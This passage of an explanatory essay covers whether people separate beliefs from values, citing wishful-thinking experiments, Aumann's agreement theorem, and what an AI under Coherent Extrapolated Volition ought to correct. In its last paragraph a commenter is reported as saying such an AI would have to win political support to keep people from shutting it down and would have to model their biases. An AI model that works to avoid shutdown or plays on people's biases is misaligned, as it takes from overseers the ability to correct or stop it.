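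These results support the line people draw between beliefs and values. A preference can change what people predict without changing their estimate of the chances. But most of the experiments on likelihood gave participants the relevant proportions, which makes wishful thinking hard. Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, are more willing to accept that desire affects expectations. They cite experiments that found a bias even when researchers assigned the desired outcome at random, and others that found one when people could earn up to $50 for accuracy.

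Desire affects judgment more when the evidence is unclear. In five experiments reported in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked 1,714 participants to identify patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were less likely to identify those patterns correctly, especially when they were harder to make out. The effect disappeared when the patterns could bring monetary gains instead, so fear seems to matter more here than hope.

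Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, investigated at what stage desire affects a prediction. They showed 147 people grids of squares in two colours, made one colour more desirable, and asked them to predict the colour of a square picked at random. They then fitted a model in which a person collects evidence until there is enough for one answer. Participants needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, which is compatible with desire leaving their beliefs unchanged. But they also more readily took what they saw as favouring that colour, which is harder to reconcile with a clean division between beliefs and values.

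Another experiment suggests that the effect depends on how people reason. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, had 193 students estimate the probability that a computer had drawn a ball from Urn X rather than Urn Y. The urns stood on one of two carts, and the students did not know which cart the computer had used. In one version, both urns and both carts were equally likely.

| | Purple balls in Urn X | Purple balls in Urn Y | Probability of X after a purple ball |
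|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% | 74% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% | 29% |
| Both carts taken into account | 52.5% | 55% | 49% |

The correct answer after a purple ball is 49%. Someone who relies on whichever cart better explains the ball will choose Cart B, since it has more purple balls overall, and answer 29%. Their answer can jump to 74% just because they decide that Cart A is the better explanation.

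In half of the rounds, Qiao paid the students about 13 cents more if the urn was X, whatever they had guessed. This raised their estimates for X by 1.7 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.4 points among the roughly 17% whose answers in the other rounds were consistent with relying on a single cart, and 0.5 points among the 60% or more who took both carts into account. So most of these students kept their wishes almost entirely out of their estimates.

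Some commenters under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* thought that people rarely make the division outside such experiments. One described someone who thinks global warming is unlikely to cause serious problems but favours a high carbon tax as insurance. The commenter argued that listeners would find this position hard to follow because they expect the factual claim and the policy to go together. Another commenter claimed they could make friends with people by adopting their belief, which they did by repeating it often enough around them. A reader found this incomprehensible, arguing that anyone who sets out to believe something against the evidence already disbelieves it.

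### Whether a chance counts for more when the prize is exciting

Even if people estimate probabilities without regard to what they want, their wants could still affect how much weight they give those probabilities when they choose. In prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people actually choose, people can give a small chance more weight than its probability. But like expected utility theory, prospect theory assumes that a 1% chance gets the same weight whatever the prize.

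Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, challenged the assumption that people give a probability the same weight whatever the prize. They asked people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When either prize was certain, 70% took the money. When people had only a 1% chance of getting the prize they chose, 65% took the kiss. If people gave that chance the same weight for both prizes, it would reduce both values in the same proportion and leave their preferences unchanged. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the assumption may hold between sums of money but fail between prizes that arouse different amounts of feeling.

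The result did not replicate in a much larger study. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, using about half of the samples for each finding. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists this one as a failure in its replication atlas. The difference between the certain and uncertain choices was small and in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.87. The best-known evidence against the assumption is now weak, but the assumption may still be false, because other experiments, using unpleasant smells and the side effects of medicines, have found people less sensitive to probability than they are with money.

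### Why people might have the division

The comments under Dai's post include two reasons for separating beliefs from values. The separation halves the work of conditioning, and a shared prior lets people pass on their conclusions without passing on all the evidence. Halving the work seems a weak reason for such a basic feature of human thought.

Another commenter argued that beliefs with no values in them are easier to use in inference, planning and thinking about what might have happened. For example, a driver who might want to go to any of 50 towns can use one map for all of them, and she can lend it to someone with different plans. If she stored only instructions, such as "turn left at the church", she would need a separate set for each town. On this view, sea slugs and Roombas lack the division because its benefits would not justify the extra complexity.

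This is probably the best of the explanations, because people's wants change by the hour and they constantly learn from others who want different things. They therefore have a reason to separate knowledge of how things work from what they want. Dai's algorithm already does this, since a programmer could replace the whole utility function and keep the mathematical intuition. But the argument doesn't require the weights on worlds to be grouped with the mathematical intuition rather than with preferences. An agent whose goals never change also has less use for knowledge that can be reused for different goals.

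Someone else in the discussion thought evolution would protect an animal's goals from revision, because an animal that unlearned its appetite for food or sex would leave fewer descendants. That would explain why utilities stay fixed, but not why people's probabilities change.

Another suggestion was that the division reflects which part of our preferences we know how to write down. People can describe a narrow problem precisely enough to calculate probabilities, and they then judge the answer using preferences they could not put into a formula. They associate the part they can calculate with knowledge and call the rest values. If this is right, where people draw the line depends partly on their technical skill and could change as that skill improves.

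### What people lose if priors are values

The umbrella example shows how a shared prior helps people communicate. Suppose the woman has seen the dark sky, and her neighbour, who has the same prior, is in a room without windows. She tells him that rain is 60% likely, without mentioning the sky. He knows that she would say 60% after seeing a dark sky and 10% after seeing a clear one, so he infers that the sky is dark and raises his own probability of rain from 30% to 60%.

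Robert Aumann, who had written to Savage about the man with the sick wife, proved a general result of this kind in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior and condition on different evidence. If their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

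The proof starts with the set of worlds consistent with their common knowledge. The woman's possible observations divide this set into parts. She would give the event the same probability, q, in every part, since otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event in the whole set is an average over the parts, so it is also q. Her neighbour's possible observations divide the set differently, but by the same reasoning, the probability in the whole set equals his figure, r. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability in the whole set, so q equals r.

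If they have different priors, the last step fails. Suppose the neighbour agrees with the woman about the clear-sky worlds but gives the dark, rainy world a weight of 0.04 and the dark, dry world 0.36. He thinks rain is 10% likely whatever the sky looks like. When she says 60%, he can still infer that the sky is dark if he knows her prior, but his own figure stays at 10%. They now have the same evidence, know each other's probabilities, and have calculated correctly, but repeating their figures would not bring them any closer to agreement.

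If priors are beliefs, at least one of them is wrong about what a dark sky means. If priors are values, neither is mistaken, and she just cares more than he does about what happens in the world where the sky is dark and it rains. They might still bargain over whether to bring an umbrella, but neither would have anything left to learn from the other.

Most everyday disagreements would shrink with evidence. If the two kept a record of the weather, and neither had ruled out the true frequency of rain from the start, their probabilities would gradually move closer. Updateless agents with their priors would also come to act alike in ordinary problems, since their policies can depend on the record. The difference matters most when evidence is scarce or could not settle the question, as in disputes about which universes exist.

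Economists and philosophers disagree about whether reasonable people can have different priors. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2006 that it depends on what they believe about where their priors came from. If a man thinks that a genetic accident unrelated to rain made him trust the weather and his neighbour distrust it, he has no reason to favour his own prior over hers. On Hanson's account, they can keep their different priors only if they also disagree about the origin of those priors. The argument is much stronger if priors are supposed to track the truth than if they are preferences, because learning that your taste for apples is a genetic accident gives you no reason to change it.

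### What a machine should correct

The practical question behind Dai's post was which human attitudes an AI should correct under Coherent Extrapolated Volition. In this proposal, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI correct people's beliefs while respecting their values. The AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. This could change their values too, but only in ways they would endorse.

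Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because she is sure that prayer will cure her infection. She wants to live, has read the same medical trials as her doctor, and reasons without errors, but her prior gives great weight to worlds where prayer works for people like her. If an AI divides beliefs from values the way people do, it will treat her confidence in prayer as a false belief, correct it, and conclude that she would want the antibiotic. If it divides them the way UDT does, it will treat her prior as part of what she values. Since she already has the evidence, the AI will then find nothing to correct and should respect her refusal.

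Most people would probably choose the human line here, which is a reason to think the proposal depends on it. But an AI that corrects priors needs a correct prior to put in their place. Its designers could defend one for infections, where there are records of who recovered. They would have much more trouble defending one for whether there is an afterlife, and the AI's answer could change what it thinks billions of people want.

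Some errors can be corrected under either way of dividing beliefs from values. Qiao's students had already been told the prior and what was in the urns when they gave Urn X a higher probability because it paid more. They made a mistake in working out what followed from that information, so even an AI that treated every prior as a value could correct it. It is hard to tell such cases from the patient's. As with bets, her choices alone may fit many combinations of probability and utility, and the AI would need some other way to decide which one to attribute to her.

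Dai pointed out that the proposal depends on how one represents people's preferences. A commenter agreed, and wrote that such an AI would also have to be a politician, because it would need enough support to keep people from shutting it down. It would have to appeal to people as they are, not just announce what they ought to want, so it would have to model the biases that lead them to blur beliefs and values.
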